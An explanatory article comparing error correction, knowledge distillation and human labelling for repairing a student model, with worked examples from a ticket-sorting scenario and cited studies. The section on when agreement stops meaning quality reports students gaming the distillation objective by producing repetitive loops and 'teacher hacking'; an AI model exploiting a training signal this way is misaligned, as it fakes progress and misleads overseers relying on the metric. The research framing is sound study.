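Take 1,000 scenarios in 50 groups. Group repairs are harder, so let q be 0.45 and p be 0.9. The first sum is about 7.49 and the second about 4.50, which gives

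one at a time: (1,000 / 0.9) × 7.49 ≈ 8,300 rounds

by group: (50 / 0.45) × 4.50 ≈ 500 rounds

| Share of scenarios fixed | One at a time | By group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 770 rounds | 76 rounds |
| 90% | 2,550 rounds | 246 rounds |
| 98% | 4,320 rounds | 389 rounds |
| 100% | 8,320 rounds | 500 rounds |

Fixing single scenarios eventually catches up. The last scenario takes 1,111 rounds on average, because the developer has to wait for it to appear. The backlog of errors that the developer has seen but not fixed never gets large in this example. According to the formulas from Chang and colleagues, it peaks at about 39 scenarios, or 22 with group repairs.

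With these numbers, group repairs need fewer rounds as long as they succeed more than 2.7% of the time, so they don't have to be easy. But the scenarios in each group do have to share a cause. If every scenario has its own cause, K equals M and the advantage disappears.

The seventeenfold advantage of fixing errors in groups also depends on handling one error per round, whereas an audit finds many at once. Chang and colleagues write that their key results hold with several errors per round, but that the size of the advantage can change a great deal. Suppose each audit contains 850 tickets from the 1,000 scenarios, including scenarios the sorter has since learned to handle. The company retrains once per audit and makes one attempt at every scenario or group in which it found an error. It would then need about 11 retraining runs to fix every scenario individually and about 8 to fix every group,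 so the advantage shrinks to about a third. In practice the advantage might be somewhat larger, since a group with 17 examples should be easier to repair than a group with one.

The model also assumes that every scenario is equally common. Suppose instead that 100 common scenarios cause 90% of the errors and 900 rare ones cause the rest. After 500 rounds of single fixes, the developer has fixed only 14% of the scenarios, but these caused 89% of the errors. That may be good enough for a ticket sorter. But fixing every scenario would take about 74,000 rounds, which strengthens the objection for a car, where a rare error can kill someone.

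A correction also usually affects more than one scenario, although Chang and colleagues assume in their model that it doesn't. Retraining on a ticket about one payment plan may well help with similar tickets, which is the aim of the near-miss counterexamples and probes in *Pioneer Agent*. The reworded maths problems in *RESCUE* show that such generalisation can be weak, so the effect of a correction lies somewhere between fixing one scenario and repairing a whole group. Chang and colleagues also assume that no repair damages earlier ones. They argue that forgetting would affect both approaches equally, but a repair that changes the student's behaviour across a whole group may put more correct answers at risk.

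Chang and colleagues would still object that grouping the logged errors misses any type of error that never appears in the log. They propose breaking the task's written requirements down into conditions and assigning each error to one of them. The developer then repairs the model for the whole condition and can see which conditions nobody has tested. They offer no experiment and list finding these conditions as an open problem. They accept that fixing single errors makes sense for urgent incidents and for tasks where the errors are few or have little in common.

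A ticket sorter already has written requirements in its routing guide, so the company can write probes for every rule, including rules with no logged errors. The company can also test a proposed group of errors before relying on it. If it suspects that the sorter mistakes several product names for software, it can leave the payment plan out of the repair data and train the sorter on the other names. If the sorter then handles payment plan tickets correctly, the errors belong in one group. If it doesn't, each name needs its own examples.

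## How error correction differs from distillation

All the repairs described so far start from cases the student got wrong, while distillation uses every input, including those the student got right. The two methods are easy to tell apart for a ticket sorter but nearly the same for models that write text, because a newer form of distillation has the teacher score what the student wrote.

### What soft targets add to a label

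Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced the standard distillation loss. A classifier computes a raw score z for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of answer i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so small differences among the unlikely answers become visible. The student learns to match these softened probabilities, which are called soft targets.

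Suppose a customer writes "My card expired and now I'm locked out", which belongs in billing. The teacher might produce these numbers:

| Queue | Teacher's raw score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% |
| Account access | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% |
| Technical faults | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% |

A corrected label gives only the right category, such as "billing". The soft targets used in distillation give a probability for each category, so they also show that "account access" would be a more understandable mistake than "technical faults". In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good model is very unlikely to mistake a photograph of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

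Let p be the teacher's probabilities and q the student's, both at temperature T, and let q* be the student's ordinary probability for the correct answer. The loss is a weighted average of two terms:

loss = (1 − w) × T² × (−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ) + w × (−ln q*)

The first term rewards matching the teacher, and the second rewards matching the true label, where one exists. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with a small w. Raising the temperature weakens the first term's effect on the weights by a factor of about T², so multiplying that term by T² restores the balance.

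At T = 3, student A gives the three queues 60%, 30% and 10%, while student B gives them 60%, 10% and 30%. At the normal temperature, both put 88.5% on billing, so a corrected label gives both the same loss, 0.12. The soft targets give A a loss of 0.84 and B a loss of 1.01 (before the factor T²). They also change each of B's raw scores in proportion to p − q, which raises account access and lowers technical faults, whereas the label would lower both.

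The extra information in soft targets can greatly reduce a smaller network's errors. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained only on labels made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. Some of that gain may come just from reduced overfitting, since the network that made 146 errors had none of the usual protections against it.

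In one test, Hinton and colleagues removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mainly because it had learned that 3 was almost never the answer. After they raised its general tendency to answer 3, by an amount chosen on the test set, it misread only 14. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits, which it could not have learned from corrected labels for those images.

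Soft targets pass on the teacher's misconceptions in the same way. They can also pass on traits that no one would notice by reading the training data, so checking for those traits requires testing the repaired student.

### The same 10,000 tickets under both methods

The ticket audit shows what each method does with the same material.

| | Error correction | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets that drive the training | The 850 confirmed errors, plus counterexamples and old tickets that protect existing skills | All 10,000 |
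| What the teacher must reveal | A verdict or a queue | Preferably a probability for every queue |
| What changes in the student | Nothing inside it with a corrector; some or all weights with retraining | Usually all the weights |
| 270 tickets where the student was right and the teacher wrong | Adjudicators throw them out | Training pulls the student towards the wrong queue |
| 150 tickets where both were wrong | Nobody notices them | Training reinforces the mistake |

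The first row slightly exaggerates the difference. Distillation also works mostly on disagreements, because the push on each score is proportional to p − q, so it has almost no effect on a ticket where the two models already give the same probabilities. But the size of the push depends only on how far apart the two models are, not on which of them was right.

A student that copies this teacher perfectly makes the same 420 errors. An operator who has adjudicated labels can use them in the second term of the loss, which counteracts the teacher's influence on the 270 false alarms. As that term gets more weight, distillation becomes more like ordinary retraining on corrected labels.

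### Learning from the student's own mistakes

The ticket sorter makes one decision per ticket, and that decision has no effect on the next ticket. A model that writes a reply to a customer, by contrast, produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If the student promises a refund in its first sentence, that promise is part of the input for its second. Teacher-written replies may never contain such a promise, in which case they don't show the student how to continue from it or take it back.

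Robotics researchers encountered the problem of compounding mistakes earlier. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a student that copies an expert and errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. Over n steps, the student can make as many as n²ε mistakes, because one mistake leads to situations it has never seen. The paper cites an example in which each output depends on the previous one. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the formula for that example gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with one if the errors were independent.

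Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a first student on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the student act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and retrain.
5. Repeat, and keep the version that does best in validation.

With this method, the number of mistakes can grow roughly in proportion to n instead of n². For this to happen, the expert must be able to recover from the student's mistakes within a few steps, and the student must be able to learn the expert's answers.

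Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. A student trained only on a human's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help because the human's laps were all alike and included no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the student never fell. In a Super Mario game, a student trained only on an expert's demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never demonstrated how to get free.

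DAgger is very similar to the audit loop. The main differences are that DAgger keeps all the expert's answers, including those that match the student's, and treats them as correct.

*Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning* (2020) applied the idea to text, with the teacher correcting the student's output at each step. To check that a teacher can do this, the study had a strong translation model complete a weaker model's partial translations. The strong model could steer them back to better text.

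### On-policy distillation step by step

In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever the model currently does, so "on-policy" means that the training text comes from the student as it is now. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, describes a simple version:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes that answer and computes, for each token, the probability it would have given that token after the same preceding text. It doesn't have to write anything, which keeps this step cheap.
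3. A script scores each token as ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the student falsely promises, "Your refund will arrive tomorrow". If the student gave "tomorrow" a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 0.3%, the word's score is ln(0.003 / 0.6) = −5.3. If the student gave "refund" 60% and the teacher gives it 90%, that word scores +0.4, so nearly all the correction applies to "tomorrow".

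The teacher's scores often show where an answer went wrong. In one example, a question asked how many ice cubes remained in a hot frying pan, and the student treated it as pure arithmetic. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began this wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the preceding text. An audit of final answers would flag the wrong result without locating its cause.

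At this point distillation resembles error correction, because the student's own behaviour determines which situations the teacher evaluates, and the largest corrections fall where the two models differ. But distillation doesn't check which model is right. If the company does pay refunds by the next day and the teacher lacks that information, training will suppress the student's correct statement as strongly as it would a false one.

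On-policy distillation adds little for the ticket sorter. The sorter picks one queue for each ticket, and that choice doesn't depend on its earlier outputs, so distilling on live tickets already covers the inputs it receives.

### What the two divergences punish

A distillation loss needs a measure of how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's p. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which comes in two directions:

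forward divergence = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

reverse divergence = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Minimising the soft-target loss amounts to minimising the forward divergence, which penalises the student for assigning low probability to outputs that have high probability under the teacher. Training on the token scores in on-policy distillation minimises the reverse divergence, which penalises the student for assigning high probability to outputs that have low probability under the teacher.

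Suppose there are two good ways to open a reply and one bad one, a false promise:

| | Good opening 1 | Good opening 2 | False promise | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% | – | – |
| Student A | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Student B | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.88 |

Student A opens almost every reply the same way, and student B makes a false promise in about one in five replies. Measured by forward divergence, B is a much better copy of the teacher. Reverse divergence ranks A higher, which is the ranking an operator trying to remove an error would want.

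The reverse divergence is poor at teaching an answer the student never tries, because training scores only the tokens the student writes. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked at tokens that the teacher favoured and the student neglected. The student gave the median one a probability of about 0.02%. At that rate, the chance of the token appearing in any of four attempts is less than one in a thousand.

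### Cost and accuracy

Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, warn against always choosing the strongest teacher. In experiments they cite, with the student's size and training budget fixed, better teachers improved the student up to a point, then made it worse. Those experiments used fixed reference text, so the results may not carry over exactly to text the student writes. The survey also cites evidence from mathematics that a teacher's continuations become less accurate as the student-written text before them gets longer. A teacher that scores well on its own tests can therefore still be unreliable on a long, flawed answer.

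The best-known compute figures come from Alibaba's Qwen team, and Thinking Machines Lab reproduces them. The team took a model trained by ordinary distillation and compared two ways to continue training it. One was reinforcement learning, which here rewarded whole answers without showing which step was wrong. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of hard science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | GPU hours |
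|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation got better results with a tenth of the computing time. But the 1,800 hours don't include producing the strong teacher, which is often done with reinforcement learning, so the saving applies to operators who already have a teacher.

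Thinking Machines Lab compared on-policy distillation with ordinary distillation, which trains the student on teacher-written answers. After training on 400,000 of these answers, the lab's student scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. The lab estimated that reaching 70% with more teacher-written answers would have taken about two million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation as on-policy distillation, with the lower figure applying if the teacher's answers already exist. These estimates are extrapolated from a trend line, since nobody ran the longer training.

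An operator can save more compute by collecting the student's answers and the teacher's scores once and reusing them. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) reports about 22 GPU hours for this approach, compared with 36 to 48 for versions that keep generating new text. Reuse also repeats every mistake in the teacher's scores, so the paper's method gives more weight to answers that resemble what the student can learn from problems the teacher solved. This weighting improved results by up to 2.7 percentage points.

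It's less clear that on-policy distillation teaches a student anything new. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) used it to raise a small model's accuracy on three years of AIME problems from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to its teacher's 39.3%. After sampling up to 1,024 answers from the original student and checking solutions by hand, they found no problems that only the trained student could solve. Training had made right answers more frequent on problems the student could already solve occasionally.

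The check was slightly uneven, because the original student got extra attempts on disputed problems and the trained one didn't. Still, the result suggests that if a student writes the right refund date in three replies out of ten, on-policy distillation can probably make it do so reliably. But if the student has never learned that a product name refers to a payment plan, scoring its own replies is unlikely to teach it that, however many are scored.

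Training on teacher-generated text may do more to widen the range of problems a student can solve than training on student-generated text. In *Learning What to Imitate* (2026), a small student trained on student-generated solutions got 11.1% of its attempts at AIME 2024 right, compared with 8.7% after training on teacher-generated ones. But with 64 attempts per problem, the student trained on the teacher's solutions solved 46.7% of the problems at least once, compared with 41.7% for the other. The second difference is only one or two problems out of 30 and could be due to chance. A method that mixed the two sources did best on both measures.

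### Teachers that provide only text

Scoring tokens requires the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, and many commercial models don't provide them. The simplest alternative is to train the student on the teacher's answers, which is ordinary distillation without soft targets. LLM2LLM also used only text from the teacher, in the form of new practice problems.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, found a way to keep the student's own answers at the centre. Their method, ROPD, works as follows for each prompt:

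1. The teacher writes four answers and the student writes eight.
2. A model compares the two groups and writes 4 to 12 criteria that a good answer should meet, each with a weight. The criteria reflect what the teacher's answers have and the student's lack.
3. A model checks each student answer against each criterion, without seeing the teacher's answers or knowing who wrote the one it is checking.
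4. The answer's reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In one example, the problem has no solution because an expression that would have to be even is always odd. One student answer got most of the reasoning right but missed the general proof, and another invented a derivation and guessed 337. The grading criteria had a total weight of 22. The first answer met criteria worth 17, for a reward of 0.77, and the second met criteria worth 5, for 0.23. A judge that gave each answer a single score rated them 0.70 and 0.55.

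Hong and colleagues compared ROPD with other methods using the same student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and an open teacher whose probabilities were available:

| Method | What the teacher provides | Average accuracy on four maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | – | 15.6% |
| Training on the teacher's answers | Text | 17.3% |
| On-policy distillation with token scores | Probabilities | 32.8% |
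| ROPD | Text | 45.9% |
| Teacher | – | 56.5% |

ROPD also reached the token-scoring method's best AIME 2024 result in 5.5 hours instead of 34.4. To explain the gap, Hong and colleagues measured how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The criteria scored 0.90, while the teacher's probabilities scored only 0.35, so wrong answers tended to get higher probabilities than right ones. A fluent wrong argument can resemble the teacher's writing more closely than a correct argument in an unfamiliar style does.

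The criteria have an advantage here because they can contain the teacher's conclusion. In the example above, one criterion required the answer to identify the odd-and-even contradiction and conclude that there is no solution. This is effectively checking against a reference answer, so a wrong teacher will produce wrong criteria. When GPT-5.2 served as a text-only teacher, ROPD averaged 49.3% on the four tests, while a baseline in which a judge gave single scores averaged 46.7%. Much of the benefit may come from having a strong model judge the student's own answers, with the detailed criteria adding a few points.

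For customer replies, the criteria would resemble the written assertions used in an audit. People can read the criteria and remove the wrong ones before training, which is hard to do with millions of token probabilities.

### When agreement stops meaning quality

Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse divergence "unhackable" because a low value always means the teacher gives the student's text a high probability. Later experiments showed that this guarantee is weak, because the teacher computes each probability given what the student has already written, and some text makes almost any continuation predictable.

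Yu and colleagues found that students trained this way increasingly got stuck repeating text. One wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times in a maths answer. On a fixed set of prompts, the share of answers with such loops rose from 16.8% before training to about 48% after it. When the researchers fed repeated text to both the student and the teacher, sixteen repetitions cut the divergence between them by a factor of 63. When asked to continue text that had begun to loop, the teacher kept repeating it in 93% of cases.

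The student had therefore found text that was worthless to a reader but on which the two models agreed almost perfectly. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a much smaller student that had no prior training in answering questions, on-policy distillation left average accuracy on nine maths benchmarks unchanged at 6.9%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 16.3%. When the teacher and student were more alike, on-policy distillation did better, reaching 45.7% compared with 37.8% for reinforcement learning. The efficiency advantage in the Qwen figures therefore depends on a student that already writes somewhat like its teacher.

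Other researchers had suggested training mainly on tokens where the two models agree, on the theory that the teacher is most reliable there. Yu and colleagues tested this on the mismatched pair. Training on the 60% of positions where the models agreed most gave 7.2% accuracy, while training on the 20% where they agreed least gave 14.6%. This supports the idea behind error correction that disagreements carry most of the useful information.

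Their method, TIDE, treats two kinds of disagreement separately. When the student generates a token that is very unlikely under the teacher, TIDE limits the penalty so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate the training. It replaces the token's score, a, with 2(exp(a/2) − 1), which never falls below −2. The false promise of "tomorrow" would score −1.9 instead of −5.3. When the student gives too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, TIDE trains it directly on the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, so the student doesn't have to generate one by chance first. Accuracy rose to 20.3%, and the average answer shrank from about 22,400 tokens to 7,300. For the well-matched pair, the gain was only one point.

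Cui and colleagues reproduced a similar collapse with another pair of models. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Of the teacher's own answers, 2.1% hit the limit and none were severely repetitive. A teacher that writes well can therefore still give high scores to bad writing. Before training, the operator should rank a sample of the student's answers by the teacher's scores and read the highest-ranked ones.

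Excluding answers that reached the length limit from training raised average accuracy by 3.1 points. Training the student on good answers beforehand also reduced the collapse, because the student then produced fewer bad answers for the teacher to reward.

Ordinary distillation can go wrong in a related way. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) define teacher hacking as training that moves the student closer to the teacher but further from the truth. They needed a known truth to measure this, so they used a 3-billion-parameter model as a stand-in for the truth. They trained a smaller teacher to imitate this model, and a still smaller student to imitate the teacher.

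When the student trained for 50 passes over the same stored answers, its distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the truth fell at first and then rose. The student kept getting closer to the teacher on new prompts too, so this isn't ordinary overfitting. Generating fresh answers for each pass, from either the teacher or the student, prevented the problem. More varied prompts and a larger store of teacher answers also helped and took less compute.

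Training on student-written text fixed the problem in 2025 but caused collapse in 2026, probably because the students started from different points. Tiapkin and colleagues first trained both teacher and student on answers from the "true" model, so the student already wrote acceptable summaries and translations. The students that collapsed were base models that had no such training, and they wrote long chains of reasoning, which give loops far more room to develop.

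No operator has a model that is always right. The nearest substitute is a set of adjudicated cases held out of training. If agreement with the teacher keeps rising while accuracy on those cases stalls or falls, it's time to stop training.

### When to distil and when to correct errors

The choice depends mainly on how the two models' error rates compare and on whether the student can already produce the right answers.

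Distillation is suitable when the student is clearly worse than the teacher across many kinds of input. People would need a long time to check thousands of scattered errors, and the teacher's false alarms do little harm by comparison. For a student that writes text, on-policy distillation is a good choice if some of the answers sampled for each failed prompt are right. If none are, the student should first be trained on correct answers written by the teacher or by people.

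**Correcting only the errors** is the better choice when the student is about as good as the teacher or better, or when the errors are few and share a cause. The sorter that errs on 2% of tickets would get worse if it copied the teacher, but adjudication lets it learn even from a weaker teacher.

Combining distillation and error correction makes sense when the student needs to improve a lot and the errors left after distillation matter. Distillation should come first, because running it second would undo part of the repair by pulling the student back towards the teacher's answers on the 270 tickets the teacher got wrong. The correction stage also needs a different teacher, or people, because the distilled student's answers now match the old teacher's.

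The one good reason to distil after a repair is to recover skills that retraining damaged. The best teacher for this is the student as it was before the repair. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on a mix of internal company documents and general conversations. Its score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original model, using general prompts unrelated to the documents, brought instruction following back to 83%, and the company score rose further to 41%. An operator who copies this should keep the repaired kinds of ticket out of the prompts, because the old student would teach its old mistakes again on those tickets.

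## How it compares with correction by human labels

In correction by human labels, people do all the work that the teacher model would otherwise do. This usually costs far more per ticket than running a model, but people can catch mistakes that the student and every other available model make.

### Human correction at Airbnb

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb built this kind of correction into its customer support. A model drafts two replies to each customer. A support worker picks the better one, records whether they used it and why, rates the documents the model relied on, and adds any policy or fact it was missing. Forty workers labelled more than 5,000 cases alongside their ordinary work, at about 11 a day each.

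Airbnb used the live labels to retrain the models that find documents, rank them and write replies. The score for correct replies rose from 0.851 to 0.882, compared with 0.868 after training on labels people had made outside live conversations. This comparison favored the live labels because the test cases came from the same stream as those labels. Updating the models took weeks instead of three months.

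Airbnb also has a model check the workers' labels. This filter removed 14.3% of the examples for the document models and 34.5% of those for the reply model. Without it, the system found 67.0% of the relevant documents instead of 70.8%, the same share as with the older labels.

The best argument for human labels, though, is that only people identify missing knowledge. The worker who solved the customer's problem may know of an unwritten practice that appears in no model's training data. Such knowledge is easy to lose. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the notes on missing knowledge that workers wrote during the conversation, but with only 63.9% of those they wrote afterwards.

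### Labels per error found

The best argument for a model teacher is that it saves labour. If people review all 10,000 tickets in the audit, they find 1,000 errors at 10 labels per error. If they review only the 1,120 tickets the teacher flags, they find 850 errors at about 1.3 labels per error. The other 150 errors are among the 8,880 tickets the teacher accepted, and finding them takes about 59 labels per error.

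With the same teacher, the labels needed per error change with the student's error rate:

| Student's error rate | Review every ticket | Adjudicate the flags | Search the accepted tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1.1 | 27 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.3 | 59 |
| 5% | 20 | 1.7 | 124 |
| 2% | 50 | 2.7 | 318 |
| 1% | 100 | 4.5 | 641 |

The teacher reduces human labeling by a larger share as the student's errors get rarer. Checking only the tickets the teacher flags takes about a quarter as many labels per error found as checking every ticket when the student errs on 20% of tickets, and less than a twentieth as many when it errs on 1%. The reduction can't exceed a factor of about 28, which is this teacher's detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate.

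Human review is more worthwhile when errors are more serious. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) paid crowd workers $0.41 per example, but had to discard the work of 23 out of 41 people, which raised the price to $0.93 per usable example. Labels from local students cost $0.69 each. At $0.93 per label, each error among the accepted tickets costs about $55 to find, or almost $300 if the student model errs on only 2% of tickets. That is too much to pay to catch a ticket that would reach the right department an hour late, but it may be cheap for a missed report of fraud. The company could therefore have people read every accepted ticket that mentions fraud and only a random sample of the rest.

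Another way to catch the missed errors is to use a teacher that flags more tickets. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a panel of models caught 97.4% of the errors that the author had marked in translations from Pali, but it also flagged about a third of the correct translations. A teacher with those rates would flag 3,935 of the 10,000 tickets and catch 974 errors. People would find 124 more errors than with the original teacher, using about 23 extra labels for each. Searching the accepted tickets would take more than twice as many labels per error.

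The teacher's price matters too. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that labelling an example costs at most $0.0025 with a self-hosted model and about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro, assuming 10,000 tokens per example. If a human label costs $0.93, the total cost per error found would be about $1.26 with the self-hosted model, $5.47 with GPT-5.2 Pro and $9.33 with full human review. Full review would be cheaper per error than GPT-5.2 Pro if a human label cost less than about $0.49. These figures assume that both models are as accurate as the ticket teacher.

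### How reliable people are

Research on visual search suggests that people miss some of the errors they read, but the calculations so far assume that they catch every one. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of trials. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare.

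If reviewers missed 40% of the sorter's errors, they would find only 600 by reading all 10,000 tickets, fewer than the teacher flags. Reading a ticket is different from searching a picture, so the true miss rate could be much lower. Still, people who check a long run of mostly correct answers may stop expecting mistakes. Hiding the student's answer, as in adjudication, should also help with this, because reviewers then choose a queue for each ticket instead of looking for rare mistakes.

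Reliability also depends on who does the labelling. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that language models agree with human coders about as often as the coders agree with one another, and that crowd workers agree with the coders less often. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) finds that a carefully set-up model labelled evaluative language more accurately than trainee linguists and about as accurately as a senior researcher.

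*Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite. Replacing any member of a four-person panel with a model significantly reduced agreement within the panel. But the panel's two experts agreed with each other less than one of them agreed with a non-expert. People also chose a different label for 16.4% of 298 videos when they watched the videos instead of relying on the metadata. An operator who wants better human labels should therefore give people the customer's payment record before paying for more senior reviewers.

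### Students trained on human and model labels

A few wrong labels may do little harm in training, so the resulting students' performance is a more useful test. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Crowd workers and GPT-5.2 labelled the same 3,800 comments, and GPT-5.2 then labelled the rest of a larger pool. The table shows F1 averaged over the two classes, measured against the majority vote of human annotators.

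| Student | 3,800 human labels ($316) | 3,800 model labels ($4) | 24,774 model labels ($28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |

With equal numbers of labels, students trained on human labels and students trained on model labels performed similarly, except that ModernGBERT did better with model labels. The larger set of model labels produced better students than the human labels in three of four cases, at about a tenth of the cost. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because each human training label came from a single crowd worker. A majority vote of three workers would probably have been more accurate, but three times as expensive.

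Students trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Their confidence was above 90% in 11% to 30% of their errors with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with an open-weight model's labels, compared with 2% to 14% with human labels. An operator who later audits the outputs a student is least sure of would miss more of its errors if it was trained on model labels than if it was trained on human labels.

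Human labels look even less cost-effective when the task is to write good answers. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on pairs of answers labelled to show which was better. They estimated that a human-labelled pair cost $1.30, while a pair that models wrote and labelled cost one or two cents.

The model-made data helped most within the first few hundred dollars and then stopped helping. On general helpfulness, $13,000 of human data beat the best result from model-made data for two of the three students. On summarising, human data never caught up with model-made data. One student's win rate against reference summaries fell from 41% to 20% after $300 of human data, and took about $7,800 to recover.

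A model judged these answers and may have favoured model-like writing, although it agreed with two human readers about as often as they agreed with each other. The two kinds of data also contained different prompts and answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of who chose the better answer. Neither kind targeted the student's own errors, though doing so should make each human label more valuable.

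### Sending selected cases to people

Banerjee and colleagues also split a $13,000 budget between human and model-made data. The mixtures almost never beat the best result from a single source, and sometimes did worse than either source alone. But the researchers combined the sources without regard to which cases needed a person.

In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) chose more carefully which cases people would review. GPT-4o labelled every item and then, in a separate prompt, estimated the probability that each label was wrong. People reviewed the items with the highest estimates, and the researchers trained a small student model on the resulting labels. They set the number of reviews equal to the number of labels GPT-4o had got wrong.

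| Task | Share people reviewed | Model labels only | Selected human review | Human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 12% | 81.6% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| Clothing | 22% | 82.9% | 89.2% | 93.0% |
| Car models | 10% | 83.7% | 86.0% | 87.9% |
| Emotion in text | 18% | 79.0% | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Irony in text | 34% | 60.7% | 68.2% | 70.2% |
| Questions about medical scans | 30% | 61.0% | 67.0% | 67.8% |

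Except on clothing, selected review brought the student's accuracy to within about two points of what it reached when trained on human labels alone. GPT-4o is an old model, so a current one would probably need less human help on these tasks.

The way a student learns from mixed labels can matter more than the labels themselves. Lin and colleagues adjust the training loss for each item:

loss = loss on model's label + (loss on human label − loss on model's label) × R / π

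R is 1 if a person reviewed the item and 0 otherwise, and π is the item's chance of review. Dividing by π is the same correction that removes bias from a targeted audit. But if π is 0.01, a reviewed item's correction is multiplied by 100, and a few such items can dominate training. When Lin and colleagues made π proportional to the estimated probability of error, accuracy on car models fell to 11.5%. The results in the table come from reviewing every item above a fixed threshold, so π is 1 for all reviewed items. This is far more stable, but confident mistakes are never reviewed.

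*HyPAC* (2026) sends each case to a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a person. It aims to minimise cost while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit with high probability. It counts the human label as correct, so its guarantee limits disagreement with people but doesn't cover people's own mistakes.

### When a model judge gives a tighter estimate

An operator may have enough human labels to measure the student but too few to repair it. The operator can estimate the student's accuracy from those labels alone or use them to calibrate a teacher that judges many more outputs. Lee and colleagues work out which estimate is more precise, given the same number of human labels and a teacher that can judge unlimited outputs.

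With m labels, the human-only estimate of accuracy a has a variance of a(1 − a)/m. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, has a smaller variance in large samples when

a(1 − a) > [(1 − a)·d(1 − d) + a·f(1 − f)] / (d − f)²

For the ticket teacher, this holds when the student's accuracy is between 20% and 94.6%. If the student is right 90% of the time, using the teacher's verdicts improves the estimate as much as adding about 55% more human labels. If the student is right 98% of the time, human labels alone could match the corrected estimate with only 42% as many labels. This is because a nearly perfect student gets almost the same result in every human sample, while uncertainty about the teacher's false alarms remains.

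The range is easier to see for a judge that recognises right and wrong answers equally well:

| Judge's accuracy | Student's accuracy for which the judge helps |
|---|---|
| 85% | none |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 1% to 99% |

A judge of this kind therefore improves the estimate only if it is right more often than a good student. None of the seven judges on Chatbot Arena met this condition, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier test of which answer people prefer. The condition doesn't apply to PPI++, which can rely less on the teacher.

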